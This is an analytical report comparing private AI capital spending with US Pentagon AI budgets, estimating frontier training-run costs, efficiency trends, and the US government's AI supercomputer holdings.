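The main argument for adapting existing models is cost. Light adaptation takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training does, and the ministry already owns the recordings that make a military model useful. A new machine also becomes obsolete within a few years, as Rondepierre warned the committee, so a government that trains its own large models has to keep paying for new hardware to maintain its position. A government also risks starting too early. Bénard complained that Artemis, a French military data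 and AI program that Rondepierre designed in 2015, had produced no concrete results, and Rondepierre conceded that the technology had probably not been ready.

Much of the disagreement disappears once a ministry holds a model's weights. A copy on the ministry's own computers will keep working even if the developer withdraws the model or a foreign government blocks further sales, though it will fall behind newer models. A staff of a few hundred can inspect and adapt it. On budgets like Britain's and France's, weights look like the better purchase. But holding them would not let either country be the first to see a dangerous new capability, and a developer must be willing to hand over weights that are good enough.

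## How much do private companies invest, and how large is the gap?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $210.2 billion on capex between July and September 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. At their average rate for 2024, the same sum would have lasted them ten months. Their forecasts for the full year have risen too:

| Company | Third-quarter capex | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
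| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Measured at the midpoint of each range, the forecasts rose by about $85 billion between January and October, nearly twice the $46 billion the Pentagon has requested for its AI Arsenal.

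The companies' own figures support these totals, except for a difference over finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat like purchases. Amazon spent $75.9 billion in cash in the quarter, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of its earnings call. Microsoft spent $39.4 billion in cash, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Using these cash figures lowers the quarterly total to about $202 billion, which makes little difference to any comparison with the Pentagon.

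Capex also excludes some construction. Meta owns only 20 percent of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion. Its partners own the rest, and Meta will start paying rent on the buildings in 2028 and 2029.

Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by TrendForce, a market research firm, that nine cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. The nine are the four above, Oracle, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce has already raised its forecast for growth in 2027 from 50 to 60 percent. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, expects $790 billion in spending on technology infrastructure in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Fitzgerald thinks the four big hyperscalers alone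 are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027. The companies have been vaguer, with Amazon promising "meaningfully more" and Alphabet a significant increase.

### How much of the capex is for AI?

The companies mostly describe the AI share of their capex in words rather than figures. Alphabet said that the vast majority of its third-quarter capex went to technical infrastructure for AI, with about 65 percent of that infrastructure spending going to servers and networking equipment and the rest to data centers. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Microsoft's capex went to short-lived assets, mainly processors.

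Amazon's spending is the most mixed, since its $220 billion forecast also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). But in its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that its net purchases of property and equipment over twelve months had risen by $94.8 billion, primarily because of AI.

Two rough calculations put limits on AI's share of 2026 capex. The high estimate counts all capex as AI except what Amazon spent outside its cloud division. That is 87 percent of the third-quarter total. Applying the same share to $730 billion, the midpoint of the full-year forecast, gives about $635 billion. This estimate is too high because the companies also build data centers for ordinary websites, databases and social networks.

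A low estimate counts only the growth since 2024, when the four companies spent about $250 billion. That growth is $480 billion, or two-thirds of the 2026 forecast. The estimate is probably too low, because the companies were already buying large numbers of AI chips in 2024.

### How much of it trains models?

Customers have already signed up for much of the new capacity. Amazon's cloud division has a $578 billion order backlog, according to 鲍. Microsoft had $677 billion in contracted future revenue from business customers at the end of September, up 73 percent in a year, according to its *FY27 Q1* earnings release. Both sums include ordinary cloud computing and software as well as AI.

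A customer contract can still pay for training, because Anthropic and OpenAI use the chips they rent both to train models and to run them. Herrera (2026) notes in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Microsoft's cloud business helps AI companies do both. The hyperscalers' order books therefore don't show how much capacity goes to training.

Running models appears to take up a fast-growing amount of capacity. Amazon's Bedrock service, which businesses use to run models from several developers, processed nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter as a year earlier. Meta told investors that its Muse models take a great deal of computing to run, and that it hopes to cut the cost by more than a factor of ten within a year.

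If only a tenth of the AI capex went to training, that would still be $48 billion to $63 billion in 2026, more than the entire AI Arsenal request. The true share could be higher or lower. The Pentagon would also use much of its computing power to run models for staff and commanders, so counting only training would lower its total as well as the companies'.

### How frontier labs pay for computing

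According to the filings for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic pays for computing mainly through customer revenue, money from investors, loans, and contracts that let it use chips now and pay over many years.

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

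Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is a poor measure of what the company spends because most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so does the lender's right to them, and the borrower records a loss even though it has paid out no cash.

Long-term contracts involve the largest sums. Anthropic has $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. The $895.4 billion alone equals about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is relying on rapid growth to pay for it.

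Anthropic must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion of this money for computing between November 2026 and May 2033, even if it leaves the chips idle, Herrera reports. The contract averages almost $7 billion a year. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). That $567 billion comes from the October version of the filing and covers only computing.

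Amazon and Microsoft both sell cloud computing to frontier labs and own stakes in them. In the second quarter, Amazon (2026) recorded $53.4 billion in pre-tax income outside its normal operations, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. The Anthropic gain was an increase in the value of Amazon's stake, so it did not give Amazon cash to spend on data centers.

OpenAI has not yet listed its shares and will probably do so next year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Microsoft's accounts give a partial view of OpenAI's finances. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI lowered Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and raised it by $0.2 billion in the same quarter of 2026. A change in the value or size of Microsoft's stake can also produce a gain, so the improvement does not prove that OpenAI has become profitable.

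xAI, the developer of the Grok models, belongs to SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite internet service, so its company-wide spending would overstate what goes to AI.

### Comparing like with like

In the simplest comparison, the $46 billion AI Arsenal request is 6.3 percent of $730 billion, the midpoint of the four companies' 2026 forecast. This is the 20 days of spending mentioned at the start.

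Congress has not yet appropriated any money for the AI Arsenal. If it approved the request, the closest private equivalent would be a company's future commitments. Alphabet alone has $1.08 trillion of these, some extending past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The AI Arsenal request equals 4 percent of that amount.

Counting only the $33.7 billion for procurement, the part of the request that resembles capex, lowers the Pentagon's share from 6.3 to 4.6 percent.

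If the Pentagon spread the $46 billion request evenly over three years, it would spend about $15 billion a year, which would lower the share further, to 2 percent of the companies' 2026 forecast.

Fiscal and calendar years also differ. Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, so it overlaps with only the last quarter of the companies' 2026 forecast. If the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027 and spread it across the quarters as they did in 2026, they will spend about $920 billion during fiscal 2027, and the request would be 5 percent of that.

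Excluding capex that is not for AI narrows the gap more than any other correction. The Pentagon's request is still only 7 to 10 percent of the companies' AI capex, which is an estimated $480 billion to $635 billion.

Including drone spending can make the gap look much smaller than it is. Adding the $53.6 billion drone package to the AI Arsenal more than doubles the defense total, to $99.6 billion, but adds no machines that could train a frontier model.

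Secret programs are harder to account for. Even if the whole $58.7 billion request for classified research went to AI, which is implausible, adding it to the drone package and the Pentagon's $58.5 billion request for AI and joint command would give $170.8 billion, or 23 percent of the four companies' capex. Some classified AI money may be in other accounts or in the intelligence agencies' budgets, but it would have to be many times the entire classified research request to close the gap.

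Adding defense budgets to private investment can count the same machines twice. If the Pentagon rents chips from Amazon, Amazon's capex includes the price of the chips and the Pentagon's budget includes the rent. Dividing one by the other is also misleading, because part of the private capacity then serves the military. This applies to allies too, since Amazon named NATO among its new cloud customers in the third quarter. Spending by AI labs also overlaps with capex, since Anthropic's payments to Microsoft help pay for data centers already included in Microsoft's capex.

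The table shows how the ratio changes with the definition of defense AI. The narrow definition covers only the AI Arsenal, the middle one covers AI and joint command and control, and the wide one adds the drone package.

| Definition | Full 2027 request | Share of the four companies' 2026 capex | Share of their estimated AI capex | Request without the reconciliation bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
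| Narrow | $46 billion | 6% | 7–10% | Nothing |
| Middle | $58.5 billion | 8% | 9–12% | $9.6–12.5 billion |
| Wide | $112.1 billion | 15% | 18–23% | $9.6–12.5 billion |

The wide definition adds nothing in the last column because the drone package also depends on the reconciliation bill. Without that bill, the Pentagon's AI request falls to less than 2 percent of the companies' capex under all three definitions.

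The narrow definition is the most useful for judging where frontier models can be trained, because it covers the machines that could train them. The other two add mostly software, networks and drones. The middle definition is better for judging how much the military wants to use AI.

### Lack of money or different priorities?

The Pentagon's total request of $1.45 trillion is about twice the four companies' capex for 2026, and the AI Arsenal accounts for 3 percent of the request. Even without the $350 billion reconciliation package, the department would receive about $1.1 trillion, one and a half times what the companies plan to invest. Its AI computing budget is therefore small because the government chooses to buy other things, not because it lacks money.

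This argument is stronger for one company than for all four. Meta, the smallest spender of the four, released its first frontier model in October 2026, according to Gerut. Its capital spending for the year will be about $140 billion, or just under 10 percent of the Pentagon's request. Congress could fund a program that size by cutting or delaying weapons, though the states and companies that build them would resist. Matching all four companies would take half the Pentagon's request, which also has to pay for troops, fuel, maintenance and ships.

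Companies also earn money from their data centers, which gives them a reason to spend that the Pentagon lacks. Amazon's cloud division earned $17.8 billion in operating income on $46 billion of revenue in the third quarter, so a data center can pay for itself and help finance the next one. The Pentagon's data centers would produce no comparable income, so to spend as much, the government would have to raise taxes, borrow more or cut other spending every year.

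### What if private spending is a bubble?

The companies may be building more capacity than customers will pay for. If so, less private money will be available for AI in a few years than today's capital spending suggests.

Falling free cash flow gives some support to this worry. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from operations minus its capex. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the past twelve months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive through its current fiscal year.

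Amazon generated $168.3 billion in cash from its operations over twelve months, 29 percent more than in the year before. Its net spending on property and equipment rose by 82 percent, to about $211 billion, leaving a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion.

Alphabet's capital spending equaled 121 percent of its operating cash flow in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It has raised the difference from outside investors. In June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion in equity, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). It has also borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes. A company can do this only while investors remain willing, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 11 percent in late trading after it published its results.

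Profits look stronger than cash flow partly because of accounting. Alphabet expects servers and networking equipment to last six years, so it deducts only about a sixth of their cost from profit each year. Deductions for equipment bought during the current boom will continue until the early 2030s. If demand has weakened by then, the companies will have less revenue to cover them.

Demand for cloud services, however, appears strong. In the third quarter, revenue grew 39 percent at Amazon's cloud division and 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure, and more than doubled at Google Cloud. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. The technology analyst Luke Lango described Alphabet's difficulty as a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a lack of customers.

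But part of the hyperscalers' order books is less secure than the totals suggest, because some of that demand comes from frontier labs whose ability to pay depends on growth. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) emphasizes that Anthropic has fixed computing bills, while its customers can leave at any time. If those customers spent less, Anthropic might try to renegotiate its contracts or default on them. Its suppliers would then lose a large buyer and part of the value of any stake they hold in Anthropic.

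The evidence fits a boom that is outrunning the companies' own cash but still has real customers. It does not settle whether those customers will justify another trillion dollars of data centers in 2027. Even a severe crash, however, would leave most of the gap in place:

| Scenario | Four companies' yearly capex | AI Arsenal request as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 forecast | $730 billion | 6% |
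| Capex halves | $365 billion | 13% |
| Return to the 2024 level | $250 billion | 18% |
| Fall of 94 percent | $46 billion | 100% |

If capex halved, the four companies would still spend eight times the AI Arsenal request in a single year, and almost 50 percent more than they did in 2024. If AI and other capex fell equally, the request would rise to between 14 and 19 percent of the companies' AI capex. AI spending would probably fall faster than other spending in an AI crash, which could push the share higher.

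A crash would also leave the chips and data centers intact. The four companies have spent over $2 trillion on capex to date, much of it in the past three years. If a frontier lab failed, the hyperscalers that rented it chips would still own them and could lease them to a competitor or use them for their own models. Lower prices might also help the Pentagon, which could rent idle capacity or buy a half-built data center without waiting years for land and power. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and the chips would lose value every year it delayed.

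## What does it cost to train a frontier model?

Renting the chips for one large training run costs around $140 million, or about 0.01 percent of the Pentagon's 2027 request. The four big hyperscalers spend that much on capital expenditure in an hour and a half. Many defense ministries could pay for a run, but far fewer could also pay for the experiments a lab needs to decide what to run, which cost several times as much. Anthropic alone now spends about as much on computing in a quarter as the Pentagon's regular 2027 request provides for AI and command software in a year.

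### From operations to dollars

An estimate starts with the number of operations. The rule of thumb of about 6 FLOP for each parameter and token consists of 2 for making a prediction and 4 for working out how each parameter should change:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count in this calculation.

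The next step is to divide by the speed of the chips:

Chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second × 3,600)

Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2024, can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs get well under half of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 40 percent of the maximum, a chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 58 days on 50,000 chips.

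Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, uses about $2 per H100-hour as the general market rate. At that rate, the run would cost $139 million.

The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same formula but assume that training reaches only 15 to 35 percent of a chip's maximum speed and that each chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They were estimating costs for Chinese companies that use the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. Under these assumptions, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $120 million to $560 million.

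Newer chips change the total less than one might expect, because they cost more per hour. Nvidia's B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the same arithmetic. The B200 price below is an assumption, since rates vary a lot between contracts:

| | H100 | B200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful speed, at 40 percent of peak | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second |
| Chip-hours for 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 31 million |
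| Price per chip-hour | $2 | $4 |
| Cost | $139 million | $123 million |

The B200 is the cheaper choice if it costs less than about $4.50 an hour. Some developers now train in 8-bit arithmetic, which can cut the cost on either chip by up to a further half.

A large defense budget could easily cover any of these sums. The $46 billion AI Arsenal request would cover chip rental for about 330 training runs at $139 million each. The Pentagon's regular request for AI and command software, at least $9.6 billion, would cover 69. France's military AI plan would cover about two a year, and Britain's named AI programs would cover slightly less than one.

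### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It works badly for reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and software adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, and chips generate text much less efficiently than they process training data. Denain and Wu put the chips' useful speed in RL at 5 to 20 percent of the maximum in their main text and at 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, which suggests how uncertain the estimate is.

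An operation in RL therefore costs several times as much as one in pretraining. Suppose a lab follows the 10²⁶ FLOP run with an RL stage a tenth as large, and its H100s run at 5 percent of their maximum speed. That stage takes 56 million chip-hours and costs $112 million, or four-fifths as much as pretraining.

RL can be worth the money. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gain to RL. Epoch AI assumed that the extra training for OpenAI's early reasoning models took 1 to 30 percent as much computation as training the models they were built on. An estimate based only on parameters and pretraining tokens would have missed this added cost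 and much of the added ability.

The rental price also doesn't show how much it costs to buy a cluster. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the hardware behind OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the final training run cost only $40 million in hardware and energy. For the hardware, they counted only the value the chips lost during the run, assuming that chips lose about 28 percent of their value each year as better ones appear. The owner could use the chips afterward for other models or for customers.

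Buying 50,000 chips for the 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost $2.5 billion, or 18 times the rent, at $50,000 per chip including servers, cabling and cooling. A ministry can rent chips to train on public text, but it may have to buy them if it wants to train on secret recordings. It would then need enough further work to keep the chips in use after the first two months.

### The final run is a small part of research spending

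In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on running its models for users, according to Epoch AI. The final training runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, account for only about $500 million:

| OpenAI's computing in 2024 | Approximate cost | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
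| Experiments and other research | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years. The serving figure leaves out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

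Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs itself, and its estimates are rough. For the largest run, GPT-4.5, it thinks OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The lowest values for chips, time and price give a cost of $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion, though the true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research computing costs when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those costs with their own estimates of what the final training runs for the companies' released models cost. Final runs accounted for 12.3 percent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends largely on an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo video models. Without those models, the share drops to about 12 percent,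 but that figure is too low because Denain and Wu couldn't remove the research behind Hailuo from the total.

Labs spend the rest of the money on small runs that test which ideas keep working as runs get bigger, on generating artificial training data, and on training models they do not release. Final runs make up a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during research, when jobs fail and researchers stop to fix mistakes.

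If OpenAI's ratio held, a new program with a $139 million training run would spend about $1.4 billion on research computing in total. At MiniMax's ratio, it would spend about $600 million. The Pentagon could easily afford even the higher figure, but that figure is ten times the estimated cost of the training run alone.

### Adding the staff

Cottier and colleagues also estimated what developers paid the people who built GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They counted the contributors listed for each model, guessed how much of their time each had given, and multiplied by typical pay at AI companies. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of development cost. Computing hardware made up 47 to 64 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent.

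Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final training run. Denain and Wu's later spending figures imply a multiple of about 10 at OpenAI, 8 at Z.ai and 4 at MiniMax. The estimates differ partly because Cottier and colleagues counted the work behind one model, while Denain and Wu counted everything a company spent on research, including unsuccessful projects. Labs may also have begun to experiment more.

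The staff share has held up better. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half. Staff made up 25 percent of this combined spending at MiniMax and 28 percent at Z.ai, counting all employees, not only researchers. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimated $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for serving customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Staff made up at most 41 percent of its combined spending on research compute and staff.

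Adding staff costs in the proportions Cottier and colleagues found would raise the cost of the $1.4 billion program to between $2 billion and $3 billion, assuming the program could hire these people at market pay.

### What has happened since 2024

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest final training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that a single run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Total spending on computing has grown even faster, but final runs have grown unevenly. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the one before.

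Labs usually keep their training computation secret, but on December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation, and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, not just from more computing. On the same day, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which shows that the pretraining loss of its models has fallen over time. Kaplan pointed out, however, that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning.

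The example at the start of this section is therefore an upper limit on the operations used to train most of this year's Claude models, but their cost could be higher than the example's. The Anthropic count includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If a fifth of the 10²⁶ operations were RL at 5 percent of a chip's maximum speed, training would cost about $340 million instead of $139 million.

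"Most" also allows for exceptions. A commenter on the same post thinks the largest Claude models probably took more computation, and uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations as a trial figure for one of them. That would cost about $420 million at the pretraining rate. Other labs may need more computation for the same result. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data.

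A run of this size costs little compared with Anthropic's total computing bill, which was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. More than half of that went to research and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The research share, at least $4.5 billion, would pay for 32 runs at $139 million each. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Josh You. At the third-quarter rate, it spends $139 million every 31 hours. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

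According to IT之家, McCandlish also stressed that compute remains an important foundation of AI research. This is compatible with what he said about algorithms, because researchers find better algorithms by trying many ideas, most of which fail, and each trial takes chips. A lab can spend billions on experiments and then do its final training run cheaply because of what it learned from them.

### How fast efficiency improves

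Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. Models from different years are hard to compare because a test that challenges one generation is usually too easy for the next. To put the models on one scale, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and fitted a curve in which a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty. Many models had taken several of the same tests, which made it possible to place all of them on the same scale. On that scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year.

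They then separated the effect of computation from the effect of better methods:

Capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from more computation, and b is the quality of the methods behind it. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. The estimate of b's growth comes from the part of the best models' progress that computation could not explain. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year's improvement in methods through computation alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much computation.

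The uncertainty is large. Only three of Meta's model families had enough data, and their estimated yearly gains were 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the 20-fold result but had no firm reason to exclude it. Their central estimate rose to 9-fold when they looked at the models with the best methods for their time instead of the most capable ones.

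*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The estimate is based on the models that, when released, had reached or passed that capability with the least computation so far. An older estimate, for pretraining alone between 2012 and 2023, was about threefold a year.

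MIRI's figure depends a good deal on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, that used an unusually large amount of computation for what they could do. When such a model is the first to reach some level of capability, the next developer to reach it looks very efficient. That developer did use less computation, but the comparison overstates how quickly methods improve at the most efficient labs.

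All of these estimates rest on data from before 2026, and progress appears to have sped up since. Cotra and Denain (2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. A logarithmic measure of prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured this on its own code, and larger training runs or better data could also have contributed, so the acceleration doesn't translate directly into a new efficiency rate.

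### What this means for a latecomer

Suppose that a government wants to match a model that costs $139 million to train today. The price of the final run would fall as follows:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold (older estimate) | $46 million | $15 million |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | $23 million | $4 million |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low) | $9 million | $0.5 million |
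| 60-fold (MIRI, high) | $2 million | $0.04 million |

The last two entries in the right-hand column stretch short trends a long way, and I would not plan a budget around them.

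## How much AI computing power does the US government own?

The US government probably owns less than 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, judging by its publicly known machines, but it has enough hardware for one large training run. El Capitan, the Energy Department's fastest supercomputer, could perform 10²⁶ training operations in a little over two months. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations to train. El Capitan's operators would have to pause their nuclear weapons simulations during the run, and they would have no other machine of that size for the experiments that come before it.

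### How companies overtook governments

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available measurement of who owns AI supercomputers. It covers 501 of them from 2019 to early 2025, along with 225 older ones. To be included, a machine had to stand on one campus, use chips suited to AI training, and be at least 1 percent as fast as the leading AI supercomputer of its day.

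Companies' share of the combined speed rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. Mixed public and private projects make up the rest. The speed of the best public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the best company machines. In 2019 the fastest machine was Summit, an Energy Department machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 Nvidia chips and a power demand of 13 megawatts. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, a power demand of 300 megawatts and over 50 times Summit's speed.

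The 15 percent figure is probably too high. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, and governments disclose their machines more readily than companies do. If the data included every public machine, the true public share would be 1.5 to 3 percent. That share covers all the world's governments and universities, so the US government's share is smaller.

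Epoch AI's newer figures start from chip makers' sales, so they depend less on owners announcing their machines. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The remaining 29 percent includes the US government's chips, along with those of Chinese companies, SpaceX and smaller cloud providers. It probably also includes any secret government cluster, since a secret buyer would most likely get its chips from the same few makers.

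These figures credit rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. A developer can reach the frontier without owning a data center. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, but at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, by Epoch AI's median estimates.

### The Energy Department's machines

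Most of the government's known AI hardware is at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The table lists machines with published chip counts, plus Colossus for comparison. Speeds are theoretical maximums in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The last column assumes the whole machine works on a single training run at 40 percent of its maximum speed.

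| Machine | Laboratory or owner | AI chips | Status | Speed | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, California | Over 44,000 (AMD) | Running | 44 exaflops | 66 days |
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Over 4,000 (AMD) | Opened in November 2026 | 10 exaflops | 289 days |
| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | 10,000 (Nvidia) | Planned for 2026 | 23 exaflops | 129 days |
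| Solstice | Argonne, Illinois | 100,000 (Nvidia) | Announced without a date | 225 exaflops | 13 days |
| Colossus, March 2025 | xAI | 200,000 (Nvidia) | Running | 200 exaflops | 14 days |

El Capitan's chip count comes from ScienceBlog's *El Capitan Supercomputer Dominates Three Global Rankings*. Its speed comes from Pilz and colleagues, who put it at 22 percent of Colossus's. The Lux figure is half the 8-bit speed that Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists, because chips usually run 16-bit arithmetic about half as fast. The table uses the speed of Nvidia's B200 chip for the Argonne machines.

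El Capitan and Lux together have about as much computing power as 55,000 H100s. That is about 0.4 percent of the world's stock in January 2026, which was more than 15 million H100-equivalents according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Including the department's other two exascale machines, Frontier and Aurora, would raise the share, though probably not above 1 percent. The world's stock has also grown since January.

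Solstice would add more computing power than all the others combined. It would be about as fast as Colossus was in March 2025, but it had no completion date, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. The government may not own all of it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry" but doesn't specify how the partners will divide the machine. According to the same announcement, researchers will use the Argonne machines to train new frontier models for open science, so the department intends to train large models of its own.

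Even a small machine like Lux can take a long time. In October 2025, the Department of Energy (2025) promised it for early 2026, "at record speeds". Lux entered the TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, on November 16, 2026, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). A larger machine, Discovery, should follow in 2028, and the two will cost more than $1 billion together, according to TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers*. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, plans two more machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips (NNSA, 2026).

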